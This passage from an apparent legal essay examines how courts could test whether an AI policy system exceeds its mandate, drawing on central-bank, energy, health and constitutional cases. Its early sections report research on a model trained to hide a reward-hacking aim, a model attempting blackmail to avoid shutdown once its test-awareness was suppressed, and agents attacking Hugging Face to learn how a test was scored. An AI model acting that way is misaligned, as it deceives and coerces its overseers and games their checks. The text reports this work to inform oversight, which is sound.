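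The model seems to use these patterns in producing its answers. When the researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" appeared inside the model, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. A researcher at Google DeepMind has since repeated some of the paper's findings on a model from outside Anthropic.

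For a court, the most relevant experiment used a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden aim, which was to give answers that suited the known biases of the software that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Gurnee and colleagues asked it ordinary questions, such as what 17 times 23 is. As it began to answer, the words "reward" and "bias" were consistently among its strongest internal patterns. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim. In the case of the edited score file, "manipulation" appeared while the model typed the false figures. Both results are signs of unstated aims behind unremarkable text. However, a claimant would not know the hidden aim in advance, as the researchers did, and so would not know which words to count.

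The same paper shows why a judge should be careful with repeat tests. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down, but did so in none of 180 runs. Patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional" suggested that the model had noticed the staging. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still declined in the great majority, so its good behaviour did not depend only on spotting the test. But an expert who replays a decision for a court may partly be measuring how the system acts when it takes the situation to be unreal.

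Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that this kind of inspection is enough to monitor a model. Well-practised behaviour may bypass the patterns they can read, and ideas that no single word expresses may not show up clearly.

The method also yields a list of words without the relations between them, and the purpose test depends on those relations. Suppose a system decides to buy government bonds, and the list at that moment includes "inflation" and "deficit". Under *Weiss*, the purchase is lawful if the aim is price stability and the relief for the treasury is only a foreseen effect. But "deficit" could appear because relief was the aim, because the system foresaw it, or because the system treated it as a reason against the purchase. An expert could suppress the pattern behind "deficit" and see whether the decision changed. That would be better evidence, but it might not settle the case, because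 a system that had only taken the effect into account could also change its decision.

### Reconstructing an aim from the logs

Investigators can also infer a system's purpose from what it did. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

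Nobody had given the agents that aim. A court would want this kind of finding, and METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reached it. That took two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. The Decoder reports METR's view that a full investigation of how the agents' reasoning developed, and of the root causes, could take weeks or months. Investigators also cannot assume that a record is genuine. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined were false.

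An AI policy system could keep every document it consulted, every option it rejected and every draft. No central bank has ever given judges a comparable record. Central bank minutes summarise a few hours of discussion and leave out what the members thought before they reached a decision. A fuller record gives an investigator a better chance of finding a contradiction, even if no single entry explains why the system acted.

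### What a court could demand

Sales also lists good audit trails among the benefits of automation in an earlier lecture, *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025), but adds that they help only if people can understand the record, which for many systems they cannot. In *AI and Public Law* he says that opaque algorithms are in tension with the rule that officials must use their powers for proper purposes.

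British judges would also have to change how they work. In judicial review they seldom hear witnesses or order a public body to hand over documents. They rely on the body's duty of candour, which obliges it to explain the relevant facts and its reasoning fully. An official who does not know why the system acted cannot explain its decision to the court, however candid they are. Sales therefore expects judges to need more expert evidence, with cross-examination, and sometimes access to code under confidentiality rules. He would also have them extend the usual three-month time limit more readily, since an outsider may need that long just to gather evidence about an opaque system.

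British courts have ruled against automated decision-making without having to find a machine's purpose. In *Johnson*, one of two cases Sales discusses, software calculated welfare payments from the wages a claimant received each month. If a payday fell on a weekend, two months' wages could be counted in one period, sharply reducing the benefit. The Court of Appeal held the rule irrational. In *Bridges*, the court found that the police had left officers too much discretion over whom to scan with facial recognition, and had not properly checked the software for racial bias. People had written the rule in *Johnson* and deployed the cameras in *Bridges*, so the judges could examine what those people had done. An official who deploys an AI policy system also has a purpose, but for every measure that purpose is to carry out the mandate. A judge who examined it would learn no more about a particular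 measure than the objective function already shows.

Sales's most useful proposal for the purpose test is to shift the burden of explanation to the public body. He suggests that if there are signs that something is wrong with a system as a whole, the court could require the body to explain how the system works and what it has produced, because the body holds that information. A court could go further than he proposes and require proof of the aim behind a challenged measure.

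The result would then depend on what the court accepted as proof. If the system's own written reasons were enough, the public body would nearly always win, and the complaint about the ECB's press releases would apply again. If the body had to prove that no other aim played any part, it would nearly always lose, because no current method can show that. A workable standard would probably lie in between; the court could ask for reasons that the system recorded at the time and that still predict its decisions when an independent expert changes the facts.

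No court has set such a standard, and it would be stricter than anything the EU Court asked of the ECB. A human committee could seldom meet it, since its members may vote for the same interest rate for different reasons and nobody can rerun the meeting. The standard could still be fair to an AI system, because software can be rerun and because an AI's stated reasons may lack a check that a committee's have. If a central bank's stated reasons were a pretext, several people in the room would know, and one of them might tell a journalist or resign.

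## Judging by direct effect in electricity, housing, health and the environment

Proving why an AI system acted is difficult, but this would matter less if judges could look only at what its measure does. The direct-effect test seems to allow this, because judges applying it assign an act to the field it affects directly and ignore indirect effects. A new bus fare would count as transport policy, since the extra traffic it causes on the ring road is an indirect effect.

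The EU Court of Justice used a version of this idea when it disregarded the "indirect effects" of bond purchases. Judges have also decided how far an electricity regulator, a public health agency, the World Health Organization and the Canadian Parliament could go when their work reached into another authority's field. The regulator won its case, and the other three lost all or most of theirs.

### How closely an act must serve the mandate

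Under American law, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale sales of electricity between states, in which power companies buy it to resell. The states oversee retail sales to the homes and firms that use it. FERC must also ensure that any practice "affecting" wholesale prices is fair.

Regional operators set wholesale electricity prices by auction. In an example from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), four power plants each offer one unit of electricity, at $10, $20, $30 and $40. If three units meet demand, the operator takes the three cheapest offers and pays each plant $30. On a hot afternoon, air conditioners push demand up, so the operator also needs the fourth plant, and all four plants receive $40. Households do not cut back, partly because many states keep retail prices steady when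 wholesale prices jump.

Operators therefore began to pay some customers to use less at such times. If a store offers to give up a unit for $35, the operator takes that offer before the $40 plant's, and the wholesale price falls for everyone. The operators' association estimated that a 3 per cent cut in peak use would lower prices in one market by 6 to 12 per cent. In 2011 FERC ordered operators to pay these customers the same price as power plants, as long as this saved wholesale buyers money.

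The Electric Power Supply Association objected that FERC was reaching into the retail market, because the rule paid retail customers to buy less electricity. If a factory pays $10 for a unit of electricity and could have earned $5 by not using it, the unit costs the factory $15 in total. In the association's view, FERC had in effect raised the retail price, which only the states may set. A federal appeals court agreed, called the rule "direct regulation of the retail market" and struck it down as beyond FERC's authority.

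The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to two. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, reasoned that the word "affecting", read literally, would let FERC regulate steel, fuel, labour and eventually the whole economy, since they all influence the price of electricity. The Court therefore limited FERC to practices that "directly affect" wholesale prices. The payments easily met this standard, because an operator accepts a customer's offer only if it lowers the wholesale price.

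The Court applied a different standard to the side effect. It accepted that FERC's wholesale rules affect retail sales, sometimes substantially, and called this "of no legal consequence". FERC would exceed its mandate only if it set the terms of retail sales, for example by ordering every household to buy a fixed amount of power. So the Court used directness to decide whether the rule was close enough to FERC's own task, but looked at the kind of transaction the rule governed to decide whether it intruded on the states' authority.

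Five years later, a public health agency failed to show that its action was closely enough linked to its task. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) banned landlords in areas with many infections from evicting tenants who declared that they could not pay. It relied on a 1944 law that lets it make rules "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease between states. The law then lists inspection, fumigation, disinfection, pest extermination, the destruction of infected animals, and "other measures".

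In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), six of the nine justices allowed a lower court's judgment against an eviction ban to take effect. This was an emergency ruling without oral argument, but the majority thought the landlords were "virtually certain" to win. The majority reasoned that the measures listed in the law act on the disease itself, while the ban had only a "downstream connection" to it, since some evicted tenants might move to another state while infected.

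The majority also objected that the ban covered at least 80 per cent of the country, carried criminal penalties, and changed landlord-tenant law, which is mainly a matter for the states. The justices expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency such an important power.

Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought the list in the 1944 law added to the CDC's powers and did not narrow them. He pointed out that the same law permits quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than a limit on evictions does. He also described a shorter route from eviction to infection, in which people who lose their homes crowd in with relatives or go to shelters. The CDC had cited studies that traced over 433,000 cases and 10,000 deaths to the end of the states' own eviction bans. The majority did not discuss these figures. They are national totals and do not show how many infections crossed a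 state line, but they suggest a remote effect can be very large.

### Effects that do not confer a power

Few effects on health are as direct as those of a nuclear explosion. In 1993 the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether using nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given their effects on health and the environment. Specialised UN agencies such as the WHO may ask the Court only legal questions that arise within the scope of their activities. The WHO's scope looks very broad. Its constitution gives it the objective of "the highest possible level of health" for all peoples and lists 22 functions, the last of which is to take all necessary action to reach that objective.

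The International Court of Justice, in its *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, nevertheless refused to answer, by eleven votes to three. It accepted that the WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but reasoned that the burns and radiation sickness would be the same whether or not the attack was legal, so the WHO did not need to know the law to do its job. The WHO's assembly had anticipated this point, arguing that no health service could cope with even one such bomb, so prevention was the only remedy, and prevention required clarity about the law.

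The Court replied that the WHO may practise only the kinds of prevention its constitution assigns to it. The use of force and disarmament are matters for the UN itself. If an agency could take up the legality of weapons merely because the weapons affected its objectives, the notion of a specialised agency would be "virtually meaningless".

The judges looked at the WHO's functions and at which part of the UN was responsible for the subject, rather than at how directly the WHO's request would affect health. A defender of the direct-effect test could still argue that the result fits the test, because a judge should look at the effects of the request and not at those of the bomb. The request would improve health only if the Court condemned the weapons, governments took notice, and one of them held back in a war as a result. That chain is at least as long as the CDC's.

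The Canadian case concerned a statute that used effects to define its reach. Canada's constitution lists the subjects on which the federal Parliament and the provinces may legislate, and the environment is on neither list. Under the Impact Assessment Act of 2019, certain projects, including many that the provinces mainly regulate, needed a federal assessment. Officials identified a project's harmful "effects within federal jurisdiction", and the government then decided whether those effects were in the public interest. The scheme seemed to leave the projects to the provinces and regulate only their federal effects.

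In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Impact Assessment Act* (2023), five of the seven judges held that part of the Act exceeded Parliament's powers. One reason was that its definition of federal effects included effects that the constitution does not let Parliament regulate. For example, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Wrecking ball contained* (2023), the majority thought the Act overreached by letting the government intervene because a project emitted greenhouse gases that crossed a border. Since greenhouse gases spread across borders, this ground could have covered almost any project that burns fuel.

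The majority also found that the federal effects did not "drive" the decisions. Officials choosing which projects to assess had to consider an open-ended list of factors, only two of which related to federal powers. The government could therefore assess a quarry because of a slight effect on a federal subject such as fisheries, then stop the quarry because of its effect on local jobs. The judges called this a "practically untrammelled power" to regulate the projects themselves.

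The majority did not object to side effects as such. In Canadian law, a federal statute with a valid main subject remains valid even if it incidentally affects a provincial subject. The majority also upheld the sections on projects that federal authorities carry out or pay for on federal land or abroad. Two judges would have upheld the whole Act because they thought that overlap was unavoidable and that courts should presume officials will use their powers lawfully.

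The Canadian judges were reviewing a legislature under a constitution, while the other three cases concerned bodies with narrower tasks. But the problem is similar, because in each case a law granted limited powers in a world where most things affect each other.

### Readings of a mandate that exclude nothing

Judges in several of these cases objected that the body's reading of its powers would leave nothing outside them. American lawyers call this the "no stopping point" argument, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Lopez* (1995) is the best-known example. Congress had made it a federal crime to carry a gun near a school, relying on its power to regulate commerce between the states. A San Antonio pupil who brought a handgun to class was convicted under the law. The government defended the law partly by arguing that guns disrupt education and that a badly educated workforce harms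 commerce.

Five of the nine justices rejected the defence. To accept it, they would have had to "pile inference upon inference" until Congress had the general power to govern that the constitution leaves to the states. The same reasoning would support federal laws on homework and divorce, which also affect how well people work. The majority objected that such a chain of causes, even if sound, can link almost any subject to commerce, so it cannot show where Congress's power over commerce ends.

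The CDC faced the same objection. Its lawyers could name only one limit on its powers, which was that it had to consider a measure necessary. The majority asked whether the CDC could also order free grocery deliveries, computers and high-speed internet. The International Court's remark about specialised agencies makes a similar point.

This bears on the worry that an AI policy system's mandate would exclude nothing. Judges tend to treat a reading with that result as a mistake. In court, the system's operator would have to name an action that would help the system reach its objective but that the mandate forbids. If the system's task were to raise living standards, the operator might be unable to name one, and the court would then probably read the task more narrowly than its words suggest.

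Judges also resist reading a mandate so narrowly that no regulator can act. In the electricity case, the states could not have regulated payments in a wholesale auction. If FERC lacked the power too, the payments would have had to stop, although everyone in the case agreed that they lowered prices. The majority refused to read the law that way. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, saw no problem, because a scheme involving both the wholesale and retail markets could go ahead if FERC and the states acted together.

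The "no stopping point" argument shows that a mandate must have a limit, but not where that limit lies. American judges once thought they could set it by asking whether an effect was direct, as the U.S. Supreme Court recalled in *Lopez*. In 1935 they struck down federal wage and hour rules for a local business because its work affected interstate commerce only indirectly. They called the distinction between direct and indirect effects "fundamental" and feared that without it federal power would have virtually no limit. Two years later they upheld a federal labour law and said the question was one of degree.

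In 1942 the Supreme Court rejected the distinction between direct and indirect effects, in a case about a farmer who grew wheat for his own use. Wheat grown by many such farmers has a large effect on the national market, even though one farmer's wheat has almost none. The Court therefore asked whether the total effect was substantial, a standard it also used in *Lopez*. It abandoned the distinction partly because local businesses had become national ones, which made a line between local and national effects look artificial. An AI system that coordinated many areas of policy at once could make the direct-effect test look artificial in the same way.

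### Whether directness explains the results

Directness does not seem to explain the American results, because the causal chains alone would not predict them. The Supreme Court called the effect of FERC's rule direct and that of the CDC's ban downstream, although the two chains are about equally long. Under FERC's rule, a factory was paid to switch off its machines, the operator needed one fewer expensive plant, and the price fell. Under the CDC's ban, a tenant stayed at home, did not move into a crowded flat, and did not infect the people there.

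The number of steps also depends on who describes them. The majority in the eviction case included a move to another state as a step, because the 1944 law concerns disease that crosses state lines, while Breyer emphasised the crowded housing. The majority counted pest extermination as direct, though it works by killing the rats or insects that would have carried a disease to people.

The reliability of the causal chain explains the difference between the two cases better than its length does. FERC's rule was almost certain to lower wholesale prices, because operators accept only offers that lower them. An eviction spreads disease between states only if the tenant leaves the state while infected, and most probably do not. If "direct" means that an act reliably produces its effect, judges can hear evidence on whether it does. But a majority that cared mainly about reliability would have had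 to address the CDC's estimates of cases and deaths, and the majority in the eviction case did not mention them.

Directness explains even less about which side effects judges tolerate. FERC's rule paid retail customers to buy less electricity at retail, which seems about as direct as an effect on the retail market can be. The appeals court and the U.S. Supreme Court both used the word "direct" about the rule but reached opposite results. Scalia was willing to accept the majority's standard for FERC's effect on wholesale prices, but dissented because he thought the rule regulated retail sales.

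That disagreement was about what counts as regulating a sale. Kagan compared the payments to an airline's offer of $300 to passengers who give up their seats on a full flight. A passenger who keeps a $400 seat, she argued, would not think it cost $700. Scalia answered that a customer who takes the power ends up $15 poorer than one who does not, which is what a price means. Both views are reasonable, and a judge could not choose between them by examining the causal chain more closely. The justices seem to have chosen first and applied the label "direct" afterward.

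The wording of the law explains more of the results. The Federal Power Act leaves the states one type of transaction, retail sales. If it had left them everything that affects retail prices, FERC's rule and most of its other work would have been unlawful, because wholesale prices eventually affect household bills. The U.S. Supreme Court said that the eviction case would have been different if Congress had specifically authorised the ban, so a few more words in the 1944 law would have made the same remote connection sufficient.

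The Canadian Act defined its reach by effects and covered too much. The WHO's objective alone would also have covered too much, so the judges needed the organization's list of functions and the responsibilities of other UN bodies to find a limit.

A legislature that wanted courts to control an AI policy system should therefore reserve certain activities for other bodies, rather than certain effects. A judge can apply a rule that only the city council may change how land is used, but a rule that the system must not affect housing would forbid nearly everything. Judges could narrow the second rule to direct effects, but they would then face the same argument about what "direct" means. Reserving activities also has a weakness, because a capable system may be able to cause the effect without carrying out the activity.

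### When the remote effect is the one the system chose

Suppose a city gives an AI policy system control of its bus timetable and the task of raising ticket revenue over ten years. Another law leaves land use to the planning department. The system starts a frequent line past an area of old workshops where hardly anyone lives. The line loses money for three years. Land beside it rises in value, the owners sell to developers, and by the fifth year 3,000 new residents are taking the bus to work.

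The direct effect of the decision is a new bus service, so the direct-effect test classifies it as transport policy and treats the end of the workshops as too remote to count. But the system compared 500 possible lines and chose this one because it forecast that flats would replace the workshops.

Human planners sometimes think this way too. Cities, for example, build railways partly to encourage new housing. The test still works fairly well for people because they can rarely rely on a long chain of effects. If a plan has five steps and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of success, the whole plan works about a third of the time. An official would usually look for a shorter route, so an effect five steps away is seldom the one the official wanted, and a judge loses little by ignoring it. If better forecasts allowed a system to pick steps with a 98 per cent chance each, the plan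 would work about 90 per cent of the time. A judge could then infer much less from an effect's distance about what the system was trying to achieve.

It is uncertain whether any AI system will forecast that well, because landowners and voters react to policies, and to predictions about policies, in ways that more computing power may not make much clearer. But a system that can correct its course does not have to foresee every step. It could check land sales each month and adjust the timetable to keep the change going, and each adjustment would directly affect only the buses.

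Small adjustments raise a further difficulty, because courts often disregard trivial effects. Murray and Olszynski (2024) accept that the Canadian majority requires the Impact Assessment Act to exclude such effects explicitly. Excluding them is sensible for a ministry that makes a few dozen decisions a year, but a system that changes ten thousand departure times a month could transform a district even if each change had only a trivial effect. Courts could instead add the effects together, as in the American wheat case. A judge would then review several years of decisions at once, and the claimant would have to work out which of them belonged to the same plan.

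The direct-effect test works better against a system that acts in another body's field to gain a distant benefit in its own. If the bus system ordered the workshops to close, the direct effect would be on land use, and the order would not be transport policy whatever the forecast for ticket sales. The CDC's ban failed in roughly this way, because it acted on tenancies to protect public health. The test can therefore stop a system from using other bodies' powers, but not from causing large effects in their fields by using its own.

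A court could try to close this gap by asking which effects drove the decision, as the Supreme Court of Canada did with the Impact Assessment Act. An expert could rerun the system with a forecast in which the workshops stay, but the judge would then be investigating again why the system acted, which the direct-effect test was supposed to make unnecessary. The evidence might not settle the case either, since the system favoured the flats only because their residents would buy tickets, and selling tickets is its task.

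FERC's rule also had a more practical safeguard, which let each state forbid its own consumers to take part in the wholesale programme. Kagan thought this veto removed any remaining doubt that the rule was lawful. Scalia drew the opposite conclusion, reasoning that an agency that normally guards its authority would hardly offer a veto unless it had intruded far into the states' authority.

Even if Scalia was right about that, a veto protects the other body whether an effect is direct or remote. If developers need planning permission to replace workshops with flats, the planning department could stop the change, however carefully the system had prepared it. A court could ask whether the department had a real chance to refuse, which doesn't require counting the steps in a causal chain.

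A system might still find plans that need nobody's permission. If it made a school hard to reach by bus, so many pupils might leave that the education ministry would have little choice but to close it. A planning department's veto is also of little use if the department learns of the plan only after the workshops have gone. A legislature could require the system to publish, with each decision, the effects it expects in other bodies' fields. If the system already makes those forecasts to reach its decisions, publishing them would add little to its work.

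## Weighing side effects, as the German Constitutional Court required in 2020

A forecast of side effects helps a claimant only if the size of those effects matters in law. Size hardly matters under the purpose test, and the direct-effect test leaves out remote effects however large they are. Under the weighing test, a judge compares the side effects with what the act achieves, and holds that the act exceeds the mandate if the side effects are out of proportion to that achievement. The transport authority could defend a fare rise that put two hundred more cars on the ring road, but probably not one that jammed the road every morning for a little extra revenue.

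The German Constitutional Court required this kind of weighing for the PSPP, the bond purchases that the EU Court of Justice had upheld in *Weiss*. In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020), the German court refused to follow that ruling and held that both the ECB and the EU Court had acted ultra vires.

### Why the German judges did not follow *Weiss*

More than 1,700 claimants complained that the German government and parliament had violated their right to vote by failing to oppose the programme. Under German constitutional law, a vote for parliament loses some of its value if an EU body takes over decisions that Germany never transferred to it.

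To rule on that complaint, the judges needed to know whether the ECB had exceeded its powers. They normally accept the EU Court's answer to such a question, even when they see weighty arguments against it. They depart from it only if it is incomprehensible and so "objectively arbitrary". They held that *Weiss* failed even this low standard because of how the EU Court had handled proportionality.

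In German law, proportionality involves three questions. Suppose the transport authority triples its night fares to keep vandals off the buses. A judge would ask whether the rise is suitable (do fewer vandals ride?), whether it is necessary (would guards work as well and burden passengers less?), and whether it is appropriate (do the savings on broken windows justify stranding hospital staff on the night shift?). The EU Court had asked the first two questions about the PSPP and found no manifest error. On the third, it stated that the ECB had weighed the interests, but discussed only the risk that the ECB would lose money on the bonds. The German judges objected that this left out nearly all of the programme's effects on the wider economy.

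The German judges also accused the EU Court of inconsistency. In other fields, it looks at a measure's effects. It can find discrimination in a rule that treats everyone alike on paper, and it expects a government that restricts imports to show with statistics or other evidence that the restriction works and that a milder one would not. The German judges saw no reason to examine a central bank's measures less closely. Gerner-Beuerle and Küçük, who reject most of the German judgment, concede that the EU Court demands more of national governments than of EU institutions, and they read the judgment mainly as a challenge to that double standard.

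### From the use of a power to its limits

Lawyers usually apply proportionality to the way someone uses a power. A police officer who breaks a shoplifter's arm during an arrest has acted disproportionately, but the police still have the power to arrest shoplifters. The EU treaties appear to follow the same scheme. The principle of conferral limits the EU to the powers its members gave it, and proportionality governs how it uses them. In *Weiss* the EU Court therefore decided first that the PSPP was monetary policy and only then whether it was proportionate.

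The German judges also used proportionality to settle the first of these issues. They reasoned that the EU Court's generous reading of the undefined term "monetary policy" may be acceptable if a careful proportionality check makes up for it. They thought this check especially important for the ECB because governments and voters cannot instruct it. The ECB is independent in how it uses its powers, but it may not decide how far they reach. On this approach, a programme with a genuine monetary aim can still fall outside the ECB's mandate if its economic effects are out of proportion to that aim.

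*Weiss* at least has the wording of the treaties on its side, according to *Paradoxes of Ultra-Vires Review* (2020), an article in the *German Law Journal*. It compares the German approach to a pair of scales, with the ECB having the power to act only if they tip towards monetary policy rather than economic policy. The member states would then gain a power whenever the ECB used its own too forcefully, and lose it again when the ECB held back. The article also points out that the German court had refused, in an earlier case, to use proportionality to divide powers between the federal government and the German states. That makes it hard to call the EU Court arbitrary for refusing too.

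This criticism of the judgment as a reading of EU law is persuasive, but it matters less for a mandate that nobody has written yet. A legislature setting up an AI policy system could provide that any measure with disproportionate side effects is beyond the system's powers. The harder issue is whether anyone could apply such a provision.

### What the judges listed and what they left undecided

The German judges accepted that the PSPP had a monetary aim and, despite some doubts, that it could raise inflation. They then considered its side effects. Governments could borrow more cheaply, which might tempt them to put off reforms and budget cuts. Banks exchanged government bonds, some of them risky, for safe central bank money, and their credit ratings improved. Low interest rates hurt savers and private pensions. House prices rose, sharply in some large cities, and perhaps came close to a bubble.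 Firms that would otherwise have failed stayed in business on cheap credit. The ECB might also become dependent on national politics, because it could not easily end such a large programme without endangering the monetary union.

The Federal Constitutional Court objected that the ECB's decisions contained no forecast of these effects and no assessment of whether they were proportionate. It found no sign of such an assessment in the bank's press releases or its officials' public statements either. Without one, the court could not tell whether the programme was disproportionate or when it might have become so. It did not find that the effects were excessive, or say how to weigh them against the ECB's inflation target. It added that the duty to weigh them grew stricter as the programme grew and continued, and by then the purchases exceeded €2 trillion.

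The ECB lost because it had not stated its reasons, and the judges gave it three months to do so. The bank then released enough material to satisfy the German government and parliament.

*Paradoxes of Ultra-Vires Review* infers from this outcome that the programme had probably never been outside the ECB's powers, since the ECB could bring it back within them by explaining it better while buying the same bonds in the same amounts. The fault was procedural. It is even debatable whether the ECB had failed to weigh the effects or had only failed to publish its weighing, because an adviser to the EU Court had reconstructed part of it from the case documents.

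Part of this has a reasonable answer. A builder who starts work without a compulsory environmental study acts unlawfully, even if the study would have favoured the project, because nobody knows what it would find until it is done. But few lawyers would say that the builder had no power to build, and the German judges needed to find a lack of power to set *Weiss* aside.

### Whether a central bank can weigh at all

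Nicolaides (2020), in *An Assessment of the Judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany*, calls the German test new and impossible. He argues that the treaties separate the instruments of monetary and economic policy but not their effects. The ECB may not levy taxes, but nothing forbids it from influencing spending, saving or investment, and he agrees with *Weiss* that it must do so.

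He also argues that the treaties forbid the weighing the German judges wanted, because the treaties put price stability first. Suppose the ECB needs to buy €60 billion of bonds a month to bring inflation back to its target, but buys only €40 billion to spare savers. It has then let inflation stay too low in order to serve an aim the treaties rank second. It has also decided how much savers should suffer, which looks more like economic policy than the original purchases did.

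Weighing side effects against benefits could even widen the ECB's reach. If large economic effects are lawful whenever the monetary benefit is large enough, a very effective programme may intrude further on the member states' powers than a weak one. Nicolaides thinks this shows that proportionality is the wrong test, since a body either has a power or lacks it. He adds that every change in interest rates harms someone. Low rates hurt savers, while high rates hurt borrowers and close firms that could have survived with cheaper loans, so a judge learns nothing from the fact that some people lose.

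Nicolaides's argument from the ranking of aims is strong, but it depends on the ECB's particular mandate. The U.S. Federal Reserve must pursue both maximum employment and stable prices, so it sometimes has to trade one against the other. Nicolaides himself notes that the EU treaties call for weighing elsewhere. For example, they allow a government to subsidise a poor region, but not if the subsidy distorts trade too much. A legislature could give an AI policy system a mandate that requires such weighing. Nicolaides would also accept a rule that the ECB must choose the measure with the smallest economic impact among those that achieve price stability.

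Gerner-Beuerle and Küçük argue that if side effects fix the limits of a mandate, its scope changes as the economy changes. Better drafting would not easily solve this problem. Bond purchases lower the interest on bank deposits and tend to raise share prices. In a country where most families own shares, the harm to savers may be slight. If those families sold their shares and put the money in the bank, the same purchases would do more harm and might become ultra vires, even though the ECB had changed nothing.

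Legal powers often depend on circumstances. Firefighters, for example, may break down a door only if the house is burning. The law states that condition, and everyone can see whether it is met. Under the weighing test, however, the ECB's powers would depend on a total of gains and losses that nobody has defined, and the bank might not learn that it had exceeded its powers until a court ruled against it. Someone could challenge even an ordinary interest-rate decision by arguing that the bank had given too little weight to one of its effects.

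The total of the side effects is hard to define because there is no common scale. Economists estimating how bond purchases affected rents have to choose a model, and another model may give a different figure. Even with agreed figures, a judge would have to compare half a percentage point of inflation with, say, a 6 per cent rise in rents. Gerner-Beuerle and Küçük know of no framework for converting one into the other, and Nicolaides finds no common denominator in the economic literature.

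But the lack of a scale prevents only fine comparisons. Anyone can see that saving €5 does not justify a broken leg, even though no formula converts pain into money. Judges could decide such cases without guessing, though if they limited themselves to these, they would seldom strike anything down.

### The case for counting side effects

The judgment's defenders can reply with a hypothetical case in which side effects never count. Suppose inflation is 1.8 per cent, and the ECB plans to buy another trillion euros of bonds to raise it to 1.9. The purchases would also raise rents in large cities by a fifth. Their aim is monetary, and the ECB's statute lists the instrument. They are suitable because they would raise inflation a little, and necessary if no milder measure could add the last tenth of a point. A test of necessity compares ways of reaching an aim, without considering whether reaching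 it justifies the side effects. A judge could therefore object only by weighing the higher rents against that tenth of a point.

The Federal Constitutional Court made this argument in general terms. Without weighing, it said, the ECB could choose any means it thought suitable, even if the benefit was small and the "collateral damage" high. The judges also feared a "continual erosion" of the member states' powers. If a court overturns only manifest errors, each step the bank takes can look defensible while the steps together give it a new power. A wider mandate might also harm the bank itself, because governments and lobbyists have more reason to pressure a body that can do more for them.

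This is a good argument, and the critics do not fully answer it. *Paradoxes of Ultra-Vires Review* calls the worry about accountability legitimate, and calls it regrettable that the EU Court offered no test of its own to screen out measures that do too little for their stated monetary aim.

However, it supports a smaller conclusion than the defenders might like. A bank that counts its side effects has no limit either if it may then go ahead regardless. A court limits the bank only if it is prepared to rule that the effects are too large. The German judges made the bank produce the evidence for such a ruling but did not say what would be too much.

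### Fuller's spider web and King's reply

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave a reason for judges to stop where the German court did. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, published posthumously in 1978, he argued that courts work by having the people affected by a decision present proofs and arguments, and that some problems do not suit this procedure. He called these problems polycentric, meaning that they have many centres. One of his examples was a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums in equal shares. A museum that gets the Renoir may want the Cézanne less and the Bellini more, so nobody can decide who should get one painting without considering all the others.

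Fuller compared such a problem to a spider's web. Pulling one strand changes the tension in every other strand, and pulling twice as hard changes the pattern of tension rather than doubling it throughout. He thought a court could not sensibly set all wages and prices in an economy, because a new price for aluminium would alter the demand for steel, plastics and wood, and those changes would affect aluminium in turn. The court could not hear everyone concerned, and it would have to start again after each change. He warned that judges who attempt such tasks may issue orders that do not work, make private inquiries outside the hearing, or change the problem into one they can decide.

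The size of a bond-buying programme is a polycentric problem. A judge who cut the PSPP by a third would have affected mortgages, pensions and budgets in nineteen countries, and hardly any of the people affected would have been in the courtroom. By Fuller's standards, the German judges were wise to ask whether the ECB had given reasons, which they could answer from the file, instead of whether the effects were excessive.

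Jeff King, a legal scholar in London, replied to this line of thought in *The Pervasiveness of Polycentricity* (2008), arguing that polycentric problems are so common in law that judges would have to give up much of their ordinary work to avoid them. A ruling that firms may deduct a certain payment from taxable profits changes how thousands of firms pay their staff and how much tax the government collects, yet nobody thinks tax cases are unfit for courts. Fuller himself had accepted that almost every dispute has some polycentric elements and that the issue is when they predominate. King would have judges treat these elements as a reason for caution, stronger in some cases than in others.

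King is surely right that a decision's wide effects do not make it unfit for a court. But a judge in a tax case can usually interpret the statute without first predicting how every firm will respond. In the weighing test, the judge must weigh the effects themselves, so the test is much closer to Fuller's painting collection than to King's tax cases. A sensible way to limit the problem would be for judges to ask only whether the effects are grossly disproportionate or whether the body ignored an important effect altogether.

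### More detailed forecasts, and the exchange rate behind them

An AI policy system could probably meet the German judges' demand for a forecast more fully than the ECB did. With each measure, it could publish the expected change in rents by district and in jobs by trade, with a range for each figure, and do the same for the alternatives it rejected. This would also ease one of Fuller's worries, because a tenants' association could find its own district in the forecast and come to court with evidence about it.

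More detail would not supply a common scale. Suppose the system has to choose between two ways of lowering inflation. The first lowers it by 0.4 percentage points and eliminates 30,000 jobs, and the second lowers it by 0.3 points and eliminates 10,000. The first is better only if the extra tenth of a point is worth more than 20,000 jobs, and even a perfectly accurate forecast would not settle whether it is.

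The system would still have to choose, so its choices would imply some rate at which it trades inflation against jobs. A committee also has such a rate, in a sense, but its members may disagree about it and never have to state it. An expert could estimate the system's rate by giving it hundreds of hypothetical choices and recording where it switched from one measure to the other.

This would give judges a more legal question to decide. They could not say whether a tenth of a point is worth 15,000 jobs, but they could ask who had set that rate. If the legislature had, the system was following its mandate, but if the rate had emerged from training, the system had made a political decision it had no authority to make. A law that ranks the aims strictly, as the EU treaties do, would forbid any such trade until inflation was on target, and judges could check that too.

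### Who could check the system's forecasts

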